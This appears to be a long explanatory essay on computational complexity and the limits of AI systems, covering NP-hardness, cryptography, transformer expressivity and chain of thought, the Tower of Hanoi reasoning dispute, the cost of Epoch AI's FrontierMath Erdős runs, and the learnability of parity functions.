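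In November 2020 DeepMind announced a version of AlphaFold that predicted protein shapes almost as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. The company later released predictions for about 200 million proteins. AlphaFold solves a different problem from the one proved NP-hard. The theorem covers every possible string of beads, including strings with a huge number of almost equally good folds, while evolution has mostly eliminated chains that do not fold reliably. Many natural proteins fold in less than a second, so they must be unusually easy instances of the problem unless cells can solve NP-hard problems quickly.

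AlphaFold also uses information that is missing from the theorists' problem. DeepMind trained it on more than 100,000 structures that biologists had already measured. For each new protein, it compares the sequence with those of related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together as proteins evolve, they are probably close together in the folded shape. Decades of laboratory work had supplied many of the answers, so a lower bound on computing them from scratch would not apply to AlphaFold's training. Because it relies on this data, its predictions tend to be less accurate for proteins with few known relatives.

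### Problems that are hard even to approximate

Accepting an approximate answer, as Gwern suggests, does not always work. In the Max-3SAT problem, the goal is to meet as many conditions as possible in a 3-SAT formula where every condition involves exactly three different variables. Only one of the eight settings of a condition's three variables fails to meet it, so flipping a coin for each variable meets 7/8 of the conditions on average.

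A simple method guarantees at least that fraction by fixing the variables one at a time. For each possible value of a variable, it calculates the average number of conditions that would be met if coin flips set the remaining variables, and it picks the value with the higher average. That average starts at 7/8 of the conditions and never falls.

Setting the variables by coin flips meets 7/8 of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 7/8 by any fixed margin, such as one percentage point, even for formulas whose conditions can all be met. So no polynomial-time method can guarantee this unless P equals NP.

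The travelling salesman problem with arbitrary distances is even harder to approximate. The earlier translation from the Hamiltonian cycle problem set the distance between two towns to 1 if a road joined them and 2 otherwise. If the 2 is replaced with 1,000n, where n is the number of towns, a round trip along the roads still has length n, but any tour that leaves the roads even once is longer than 1,000n. A fast method that always found a tour at most 1,000 times as long as the shortest would therefore show whether such a round trip exists, and P would equal NP. The same argument works for any other fixed factor.

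On real maps, going straight from one city to another is never longer than going through a third. For points on a flat map, polynomial-time algorithms can find a tour within any chosen percentage of the shortest length. The traveling salesman problem is NP-hard both with arbitrary distances and on a flat map, so NP-hardness alone does not determine whether a good approximation can be found efficiently.

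### Random instances and cryptography

Worst-case results do not show how hard a problem is on typical inputs, which is the subject of average-case complexity. Random 3-SAT formulas with few conditions per variable almost always have a solution that is easy to find, while those with many almost never have a solution. The difficulty seems to peak at about 4.27 conditions per variable, where formulas change from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable. A method called survey propagation can solve random 3-SAT quickly even very close to this threshold, but Aaronson notes that it fails badly when each condition has four variables instead of three.

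For a few problems, theorists can prove that random instances are about as hard as the worst ones. One is the discrete logarithm problem. Someone raises a known number g to a secret power x, divides the result by a prime number, and publishes the remainder. The task is to find x. Suppose a program could do this for a random 10% of the possible remainders. We could then solve any other case by multiplying the published remainder by g raised to a random power r and dividing by the prime again. The new remainder is random and corresponds to the power x + r. The program has a 10% chance of finding x + r, and subtracting r then gives x. If we chose a new r for each attempt, we would need about ten attempts on average, even if the original case was among the hardest.

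Nobody has proved such an equivalence for any NP-complete problem, so P could differ from NP even if every problem in NP were easy on average. Leonid Levin and Russell Impagliazzo identified a problem for which a fast method on uniformly random inputs would lead to fast average-case methods for all of NP, on every distribution that a fast program can generate. But Bogdanov and Trevisan call this problem "somewhat artificial" in their survey *Average-Case Complexity* (2006, revised 2021), and add that nobody has discovered the right techniques for applying the theory to natural problems.

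Cryptographers need hard random instances whose answers they already know. One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on almost all inputs, provide them. Cryptographers can make a hard satisfiability formula by choosing a secret input, computing the function's output, and writing a formula whose solutions are the inputs that produce that output. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, but there are many plausible candidates. If they exist, there are also rules that no fast method can learn from examples.

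The number of variables in a formula is a poor guide to how hard it is to solve. A cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. The search for a key might be expressed as a satisfiability problem with only tens of thousands of variables, far fewer than in Rintanen's satellite problem, yet ordinary solvers make no useful progress against a well-designed modern cipher.

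lazygraduatestudent put forward cryptography as a limit that even a superintelligent system would face. Suppose two people communicate by wire using devices that run only a text editor and RSA, a common encryption method. An AI system would have to break RSA or get physical access to one of the devices. Gwern replied that spies already get around strong encryption by hacking laptops, planting hardware or picking up signals from keyboards. Both are right. The encryption can hold while the secret still gets out, so Adams's proposed obstacles would work only if an AI system had no way around the hard problem.

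Adams also calls complexity theory "an incredibly strong mathematical edifice", but the security of encryption depends on conjectures. Strangers need public-key cryptography to communicate secretly over the internet, because it does not require them to share a key in advance. Aaronson points out that every known public-key system assumes that some specific problem, such as factoring large numbers, is hard, and that these assumptions could be false even if P ≠ NP were proved. A large enough quantum computer would break most of the public-key systems in use when he wrote, including RSA.

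### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 Impagliazzo, in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, wrote that there is a large gap between a problem's not being easy and its being difficult. He sorted the possibilities into five worlds:

| World | Problems in NP | Cryptography based on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Easy even in the worst case, because P = NP or something close to it is true | Impossible |
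| Heuristica | Hard in the worst case but easy on average | Impossible |
| Pessiland | Some are hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist | Impossible |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist | Possible for people who already share a secret key |
| Cryptomania | Some are hard enough for public-key systems | Possible even between strangers |

Most theorists believe the real world is Cryptomania, but nobody has proved it. Pessiland is the worst of the five worlds, because people there face hard problems but can't use them to keep secrets.

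Around the fiftieth anniversary of the P versus NP problem in 2021, Fortnow argued that people were getting many of the benefits of P = NP without losing cryptography, which he called Optiland. In 2009 he had predicted that a practical algorithm for NP problems would make vision, translation and other learning tasks easy, because a computer could find the smallest program that fits the data. By 2021 phones could recognise faces and translate speech, and Cook's group had completed its pub tour, but ciphers remained secure. Fortnow's explanation was that cryptographers choose problems for their difficulty and test them thoroughly, while most other NP problems come from nature or practical applications, which rarely produce the hardest cases.

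Optiland is a reasonable description of what people can do, but some of its benefits don't come from solving NP-hard problems. For example, a neural network that translates speech is almost certainly not the smallest program that fits its training data, but it works well because translation doesn't require the smallest one.

Solving the routing and scheduling problems that come up at work is a much weaker achievement than making NP easy on average. Fortnow wrote in 2024 that people seemed to be living in Heuristica and Cryptomania at once, since they could solve so many NP problems in practice while cryptography still worked, but the definitions of the two worlds make that impossible. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (Kabanets and Andrews, 2011) defines Heuristica as a world in which P differs from NP but every problem in NP is easy on average over uniformly random inputs. By Levin and Impagliazzo's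 result, these problems would then also be easy on average over every distribution that a fast program can generate. That includes encrypted messages, so no cipher that a fast program can run would be safe.

Fortnow suggested that theorists might need a new world, perhaps called "Practica", for problems that are easy in practice. Satisfiability researchers had told him that the hard instances are the ones somebody designed to be hard. He did not know how to express this mathematically, or even what the right questions were. Without such a theory, the only way to find out how well an AI system will handle practical instances is to try it on them.

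### Forecasting chaotic systems

lazygraduatestudent also suggested that AI systems might never predict chaotic systems really well. In such a system, small errors grow exponentially until they are as large as the differences one wants to predict. If the error doubles every d days, an initial error of e grows to about e × 2^(t/d) after t days. Suppose d is two days. The initial measurements must then be 32 times as accurate as the forecast if it looks ten days ahead, about 1,000 times as accurate for 20 days, and about a million times as accurate for 40 days. Someone with instruments a thousand times as accurate as a rival's can forecast only about 20 days further ahead.

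This limit differs from NP-hardness because it comes mainly from measurement. Making a number a million times as accurate adds only six decimal digits, which a computer can easily store and process. But it may be impossible to build an instrument that measures those digits, and more computation cannot make up for the missing measurements, however intelligent the system.

Gwern answered with an idea attributed to John von Neumann, that people will predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Control works when someone can make frequent corrections. A person balancing a broom on one hand cannot predict which way it would fall a minute from now, but only needs to see which way it is leaning now to keep it upright. lazygraduatestudent doubted that control could always replace prediction and thought that even a superintelligent system might be unable to predict accurately how the world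 would respond to its political moves. Control also doesn't help someone who has to commit to a plan and cannot adjust it later.

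## Transformers, what one pass can compute and what longer reasoning costs

The theorems about chess and route planning apply to every algorithm that solves those problems. Theorists have also proved limits specific to the transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. A transformer can do only a limited amount of step-by-step work before it produces each word, but it can do more by writing intermediate steps and reading them back. Its running cost then depends on how many steps a task needs and how often an attempt fails.

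### One pass through the network

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces one new token at a time. To choose each token, it makes one pass through its layers:

1. It turns every token so far into a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position.
2. In the first layer, it compares the numbers at each position with those at earlier positions, gives each earlier position a weight, and adds up their information in proportion to the weights. This is called attention.
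3. A small network then transforms the result at each position separately.
4. The remaining layers repeat steps 2 and 3, each with its own learned settings.
5. The numbers at the last position determine the next token.

A computer can work on all the positions in a layer at once, because each depends only on the layer before. A longer text adds work to each layer but doesn't change the number of layers, so the number of operations that must run in sequence is about the same for ten tokens as for ten thousand.

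Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and a text lists swaps of cups. A person would follow the ball one swap at a time. A machine that works in parallel could merge each pair of neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement, then merge those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. Each round halves the length of the list, so 1,000 swaps take ten rounds and a million take 20. If each layer did one round, a model with a fixed number of layers couldn't handle a long enough list. Nobody has found a shortcut that needs the same number of layers however long the list is, or proved that none exists.

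### The class TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, made this limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes in ones and zeros and outputs a one or a zero. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A problem belongs to the class TC0 if circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can solve it using gates that test whether the number of ones among their inputs reaches a threshold. Each input length has its own circuit, and a simple program must be able to generate all of them, since otherwise the circuits could contain answers that no algorithm can compute.

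The theorem is that one pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC0. In the proof, a small circuit of constant depth replaces each operation in a layer, and stacking a fixed number of layers still gives constant depth. It relies on these assumptions:

- The number of layers stays the same as the input grows.
- Each number inside the network has at most order log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens. That is enough to point to any position in the text.
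- The small networks in step 3 need only order log n bits of memory.
- The transformer answers at once, without reading any of its own output.

Every problem in TC0 is also in P. If the two classes differ, one pass cannot solve some problems that ordinary computers solve quickly, such as systems of linear equations. But *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that nobody has proved that the classes differ.

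A few limits on what one pass of a transformer can compute have been proved without relying on a conjecture. No polynomial-time method can play generalised chess perfectly when there is no draw rule, so one pass cannot either. One pass also cannot compute the permanent, the formula in the VP ≠ VNP result, for tables of every size. Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) strengthened their theorem by putting a stricter condition on the program that generates the circuits, and Eric Allender had proved in 1999 that circuits meeting this condition cannot compute permanents.

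These results concern exact answers on arbitrarily long inputs. A 20-layer network that does one round of merging per layer could still follow a million swaps of the cups. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that transformers may solve such problems easily when n is small.

### Chain of thought as added computation

A chain of thought gets around the limit because every token the model writes becomes input to the next pass. In the cup problem, the model can write down where the ball is after each swap. Each pass then handles a single swap, so n swaps take about n tokens. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on the similar task of combining rearrangements of five items, with the partial results as the chain of thought. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing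 a number from 1 to 5.

How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*:

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Order log n | Only problems that need no more than order log n memory |
| Order n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, including the cup problem, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
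| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The transformer in the last row cannot solve problems outside P, because each pass takes polynomial time and so polynomially many passes do too. To show that it can solve every problem in P, Merrill and Sabharwal had it simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the symbol written and the direction of movement. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, it adds up the past movements to get that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol written then.

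This half assumes an idealised transformer whose attention divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions and ignores the current one, and which can rescale selected parts of its numbers. Precision again grows with the logarithm of the text's length, now including the chain of thought. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, another group has since shown that transformers with the usual form of attention can imitate any Turing machine if their chain of thought has no length limit. All these proofs show that suitable settings exist, but they don't show whether training finds them.

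A chain of thought gives a transformer more computing time, but hard problems still require long chains. With t tokens, where t is at least the input length n, a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, and a Turing machine can do anything the transformer does in not much more than t² steps. A task that takes a Turing machine n⁶ steps therefore needs at least about n³ tokens, or a million for n = 100. If a task needs exponential time, the chain must be exponentially long. Even for problems in P, Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes will often be impractical.

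### The argument of "Hallucination Stations"

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that language models must fail at any task that needs more computation than they perform. A model processes N tokens with about N² × d operations, where d is the length of the list of numbers representing each token, regardless of how hard the question is. One small Llama model used 109,243,372,873 operations on every 17-token prompt they tried, whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or posed an algebra problem. They conclude that a model given a task of complexity n³ or higher, with n smaller than N, will "unavoidably hallucinate." They extend this argument to agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks on their own, and to agents that check one another's work.

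The paper's claim holds for a single pass, but a model makes a new pass for every token it writes. One of its examples is listing every string of k symbols from an alphabet of two. There are 2ᵏ such strings, so a complete answer contains at least 2ᵏ symbols, and the model's total computation grows with the length of the answer. For k = 40, the model would run out of time or money, and so would a person writing the list by hand.

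Another of their examples, matrix multiplication, does not fit their formula. A prompt with two n × n tables contains at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than the n³ steps of the schoolbook method. Faster methods also exist, so n³ is not the complexity of the task. The theorem they cite proves that computers can solve more problems when they have more time, but it does not show which tasks need that time.

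Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, escape the limit. They argue that each pass is as limited as before and that a single step may need more computation than a pass provides. But the construction for P breaks any polynomial-time computation into steps small enough for one pass. They also argue that models can write far fewer tokens than many tasks need. This does constrain models, but the constraint depends on the token budget and sets no fixed level of complexity at which models must fail.

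The argument is weakest for agents, because an agent can write a program and run it on an ordinary computer. The model then only has to produce the program, and the N² × d limit doesn't apply to the computer that runs it. Sikka and Sikka accept that systems of several models can do more than a single model can, and that researchers are combining models with more rigorous tools, but their theorem has no exception for agents that use such tools.

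Sikka and Sikka also claim that checking an answer generally takes as long as finding it. Matrix multiplication is a counterexample. To check whether A × B = C for n × n matrices, Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed in the 1970s choosing a random column x of zeros and ones and comparing A × (B × x) with C × x, which takes only about n² steps. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so repeating the test with 20 random columns misses an error less than once in a million. For the travelling salesman problem with 20 cities, Sikka and Sikka count about 10¹⁷ routes to compare, but a checker has to compare them all only if it uses no bounds or shortcuts. The textbook method takes about n²2ⁿ steps for n cities, or about 420 million for 20 cities, which a laptop can do in seconds.

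### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Sikka and Sikka cite an experiment at Apple as support. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size they could vary, including the Tower of Hanoi. This puzzle has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg from largest at the bottom to smallest at the top. The player has to rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

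The other n − 1 disks must move to the middle peg before the largest disk can move, and then move again to go on top of it. The minimum number of moves is therefore T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1. Since T(1) = 1, T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

The models had to write out every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The table shows how quickly the list grows if each move takes about ten tokens, and the chance that the list has no mistakes if the model gets each move right with a fixed probability.

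| Disks | Moves | Tokens | No mistakes, at 99% per move | No mistakes, at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,000 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 41,000 | almost 0 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 330,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 10 million | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Shojaee and colleagues tested models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with 25 samples for each puzzle size and a limit of 64,000 tokens. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with more disks their accuracy fell to nearly zero. Near this point, the models began to shorten their chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues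 concluded that the models had a fundamental limit on reasoning.

Critics objected that the longest solutions could not fit within the token limit. This is clearly true for 15 or 20 disks, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the runs above 12 disks from a revised version of their paper. They replied that the failures began well below the limit and that the first wrong move came early. With ten disks, it typically came within the first 100 or so of the 1,023 moves.

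The reply rules out the token limit as the main cause. But a model that made a mistake on 1% of moves would make its first one around move 100 on average, and its success rate would fall from 73% on five-disk puzzles to 8% on eight-disk ones. A small, steady error rate can therefore make the score collapse suddenly. Shojaee and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they tested DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, but a model can still make mistakes when it always picks its most likely token. A steady error rate doesn't fully explain the results either, because Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks after getting past move 100 with ten.

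*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a published reply, reports a different test, in which several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were asked for a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. The models wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although the solution has 32,767 moves. The reply describes the test as preliminary and gives no detailed results. Some critics wanted to allow such tools, but Shojaee and colleagues answered that well-known programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning.

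The lists showed that these models could not reliably follow a simple procedure for hundreds of steps, even when given the procedure. The programs showed that the models could solve the puzzle without doing this. The second result matters more for estimating how much computation a task takes, because people who use AI systems for long calculations can let them run code.

The Tower of Hanoi has a long solution but is not a hard problem. On every odd-numbered move, the player moves the smallest disk to the next peg, always going around the pegs in the same direction. On every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The only planning needed is choosing the direction at the start. By contrast, the key to a modern cipher is only 128 bits long, but searching for it is computationally infeasible.

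The Apple results also show that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty. The models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves, but mostly failed an 11-move puzzle in which three actors and their agents cross a river in a two-person boat. Claude typically made its first mistake on the river puzzle around the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of it are rarer on the web, so the models' training data may have included few of them.

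None of this supports the theorem in *Hallucination Stations*, because the models had enough computation for the tasks they failed. A list of 255 moves takes a few thousand tokens, each with its own pass, and one pass has far more computation than it needs to find the next move.

### What more tokens and more attempts buy

A user can put more computation into a task by letting the model write a longer chain of thought or try several times. Shojaee and colleagues compared these options by giving reasoning models and ordinary versions of the same models equal numbers of tokens. The ordinary models could use theirs to make more attempts, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the two kinds of model did about equally well. On the easiest puzzles the ordinary models did at least as well, and on medium ones the reasoning models did better.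 On the hardest puzzles both failed at every token limit tested. The benefit of extra tokens therefore depended strongly on how hard the task was for the model.

If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, then a new model, on 48 very difficult mathematics problems. The model solved six problems (13%) in each run but only eight (17%) in the two runs combined, so it must have solved four of them both times. If every problem had a 13% chance of being solved in each run, two runs would be expected to solve 24%. The formula has to be applied to each problem separately because an average success rate can combine problems the model nearly always solves with problems it never solves, and more attempts help only with those in between.

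The most detailed cost figures from 2026 come from *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. Epoch AI tested five models on 68 unsolved problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, picked them for their difficulty and interest. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 and the other for $247, and the other four models solved none.

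In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) estimate that a solution costs roughly $10,000, since a $300 attempt succeeded about 3% of the time. But they ran Astra before OpenAI had published its prices, so they used an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had really cost between $545 and $572. Astra also solved a third problem in this run, but they did not count it because its $405 cost exceeded the budget. On these figures, the run cost about $37,000 for three solutions, or about $12,000 each.

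Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems and used more than $220,000 of computation. Spending about six times as much raised the number of solved problems from three to five.

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
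| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The successful attempts cost about $4,600 altogether, so roughly 98% of the money went to attempts that found nothing. Most of the expense came from not knowing in advance which problems Astra could solve. The cheapest successes on the five problems it solved cost less than $1,600 in total.

Astra also made 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems, between two and five on each, and solved none. If its chance of success had averaged 2% per attempt, all 172 would have failed only about 3% of the time. Astra might still be able to solve some of these problems, because even with a one-in-three chance of success per attempt, three attempts would all fail about 30% of the time. The extra attempts varied in budget and set-up, so they don't reliably show how the number of solutions changes with spending.

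A better system can increase the number of solved problems faster than more attempts with the old one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Epoch AI's list gives no costs for them, so it is impossible to tell how much of the progress came from a better model and how much from spending more on each problem.

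### Why a reliable checker matters

Repeated attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one succeeded. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are right, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it accepts 100 right ones and 495 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only a 17% chance of being right. A million attempts would produce more accepted answers but leave this percentage unchanged. If the checker accepted only one in 10,000 wrong answers, an accepted answer would be right 99% of the time.

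In Epoch AI's test, the models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A separate program confirmed that each proof was about the original statement and used no forbidden assumptions. Apart from possible bugs in the checking software, this rules out false successes, so Epoch AI could run hundreds of attempts without asking a mathematician to read the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom describe another project, First Proof, in which thirty experts refereed 39 AI submissions, with two or three assigned to each. The experts could also judge originality and clarity, but they would have to repeat the work for every new system.

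Proofs in Lean are easy to check but can take much more work to write than informal ones. An OpenAI model had earlier settled a well-known Erdős problem with an 18-page proof in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the original could cite. In some of its failures, Astra may therefore have had a correct argument but been unable to write it out in Lean within the budget.

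A checker saves even more computation if it can check parts of a solution. Suppose a solution requires 20 choices in a row, and a model gets each one right half the time. If the checker can check only the finished solution, the model needs about a million attempts on average (2²⁰). If it can check every choice as the model makes it, the model needs only about 40 tries, two for each choice. The number of tries then grows in proportion to the length of the solution instead of exponentially. In mathematics, Lean provides only part of this help, because it can confirm that an intermediate result is true but not that the result will be useful in the final proof.

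## Parity functions, simple rules that are hard to learn

Whether training can find the settings a transformer needs depends on the rule it has to learn. The search can be hard for parity functions, which compute whether certain input bits contain an odd number of ones.

### Too little data and too much computation

Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, surveys the framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984 and most learning theorists now use. A learner receives examples drawn from an unknown probability distribution and labeled yes or no by an unknown rule from a known family. It has to produce a predictor that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same distribution. It may fail with probability at most δ, because its sample could be unrepresentative. A method that succeeds for every rule in the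 family and every distribution is a "probably approximately correct" learner, or PAC learner. It is efficient if its running time is polynomial in the size of the examples, 1/ε and 1/δ.

A short calculation shows how much data this takes. Suppose the family contains N rules, and the learner picks any rule that fits all m of its examples. A rule that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time fits all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that at least one such bad rule fits is then at most N × e^(−εm). This falls to δ when

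m = (1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ)).

The amount of data needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. For a family of 2⁵⁰ rules, about 3,900 examples are enough for 99% accuracy with 99% confidence.

The formula leaves out the time needed to find a rule that fits. Trying 2⁵⁰ rules one by one means testing about a million billion. Some families have a shortcut. If the rule is a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "bit 3 is 1 and bit 7 is 0", the learner can start with every possible condition and cross out those that some "yes" example violates. Nobody knows a shortcut for richer families. Polynomially many examples are enough to learn any circuit of a given polynomial size, but finding a circuit that fits them may take exponential time. If P equalled NP, finding one would take only polynomial time, so a proof that such a family is hard to learn has to assume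 at least that P differs from NP.

### When the answer must have a given form

In proper learning, the predictor must belong to the same family as the rule, while improper learning allows any accurate predictor that runs quickly. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, mention a family of scoring rules for which this distinction matters. Each rule gives some inputs one point each and the others none, and the answer is "yes" if the total reaches a threshold. Leonard Pitt and Valiant proved that no efficient method can learn these rules properly unless NP problems have fast randomised algorithms. But if the predictor may give each input any number of points, positive or negative, the task becomes a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time.

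In 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved a hardness result for a neural network with only three nodes. Two of the nodes each compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, and the third answers "yes" if both thresholds are met. Blum and Rivest showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of weights makes this network fit a given list of examples.

This result covers only methods that must fit every example with that exact network, so it does not prove that training neural networks is intractable, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Engineers can use a much larger network. Blum and Rivest gave an example of a network that is hard to train until one switches to a more powerful representation.

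Servedio cites a later proof that, under the same assumption about NP, no efficient method can learn the three-node rules, even with a predictor that has more threshold nodes, as long as their number is fixed. The proof does not cover networks that grow with the input. Researchers have found reasonably fast improper methods for these rules when the weights are small whole numbers, but not in general. Kearns and Valiant, quoted by Blanc and colleagues, advised treating such a question as open until someone finds a fast algorithm or proves that learning is hard with every form of predictor.

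### Learning parity from clean data

A parity rule labels an n-bit input by counting the ones in a secret subset of its bits. The label is 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. If the subset is bits 1 and 3, the input 110 has label 1 and the input 111 has label 0.

With correct labels, parity is easy to learn. Let s₁ be 1 if bit 1 is in the subset and 0 if it is not, and define s₂ and s₃ in the same way. Each example then gives an equation in which only odd and even matter, so that 1 + 1 = 0:

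- The input 110 with label 1 gives s₁ + s₂ = 1.
- The input 011 with label 1 gives s₂ + s₃ = 1.
- The input 111 with label 0 gives s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

Adding the first equation to the third leaves s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1. This is Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving simultaneous equations. For n bits it needs slightly more than n random examples and about n³ steps, or 125,000 steps for 50 bits.

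The method fails when the labels are noisy. Suppose each label has a 10% chance of being flipped. A sum of t equations is right only if an even number of them have flipped labels, which has probability (1 + 0.8ᵗ)/2. That is 90% for one equation, 55% for ten and barely above 50% for 25. Solving for 50 unknowns typically means adding up about 25 equations for each unknown, so the answers are little better than coin flips.

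One could instead pick 50 examples at a time and hope that all their labels are correct. This happens about once in 190 attempts, so noisy parity on 50 bits is easy. Noisy parity on 500 bits requires 500 correct labels, which happens about once in 8 × 10²² attempts. The fastest known algorithm for n bits takes on the order of 2^(cn/log n) steps for some constant c, which is only slightly better than exponential. According to Servedio, most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

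### Why a wrong guess gives no hint

In the 1990s Michael Kearns defined a type of learner that can cope with noise. It never looks at individual examples. It asks statistical queries, which are questions about averages, such as how often the label is 1 when bits 4 and 9 are equal, and receives answers that are accurate to within some tolerance. Flipped labels shrink such averages in a predictable way, so the learner can correct for them. Theorists have rewritten most known learning algorithms in this form, but Gaussian elimination is an exception. Kearns proved that no efficient learner of this type can learn parity, and the proof needs no unproven assumption. It works roughly as follows, for random inputs and a tolerance of 0.1:

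1. Take two different subsets and choose a bit that is in only one of them. Flipping that bit changes one parity and leaves the other alone. All possible inputs therefore form pairs in which the two parities agree on one input and disagree on the other, so they agree on exactly half of all inputs.
2. A guess that has nine of ten bits right therefore predicts the label correctly half the time, just like a guess that has every bit wrong. The learner cannot get closer to the answer by improving a guess bit by bit.
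3. The learner can ask about things other than the accuracy of a guess. But for any question, the squares of its correlations with all the different parities add up to at most 1, like the squared coordinates of an arrow of length 1. So at most 100 parities can have a correlation of more than 0.1 with it.
4. For all the other parities, the same answer is within the tolerance. Each question therefore rules out at most 100 subsets.

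With 50 bits there are 19,600 subsets of size 3, so the learner may need about 200 questions. There are about 10 billion subsets of size 10, so it may need more than 100 million. But 40 correctly labelled examples nearly always contain enough information to identify the right subset out of the 10 billion, because each example rules out about half of the remaining subsets.

### When the bound covers gradient descent

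Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent. Each step computes the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would affect the average error, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces that error. The gradient is an average over examples, so a learner that receives an approximate gradient is in effect making statistical queries.

In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) state that if there are N possible subsets, the gradient for the true one typically differs from the average over all subsets by at most F/√N, where F bounds how quickly the network's output changes with its weights. For 10 billion subsets, the difference is at most about a hundred-thousandth of F, so an error of that size can hide which subset is the true one.

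The bound applies to gradient descent when the gradients are averages over a very large number of examples and contain errors at least as large as this difference. Kim and Suzuki point out that the proof also assumes the most harmful kind of errors, and ordinary rounding errors may not be that harmful.

The bound doesn't cover a learner that can exploit individual examples. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed in 2020 that a specially built network trained on one example at a time can learn parity in polynomial time, essentially because the training can simulate an algorithm such as Gaussian elimination. Small data sets also weaken the bound. On 10,000 random examples, two unrelated parities have a chance correlation of about 1%, which gives the learner a little information it wouldn't get from unlimited data. Kim and Suzuki extended the bound to finite data sets, but with a weaker guarantee.

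### Neural networks that learned small parities

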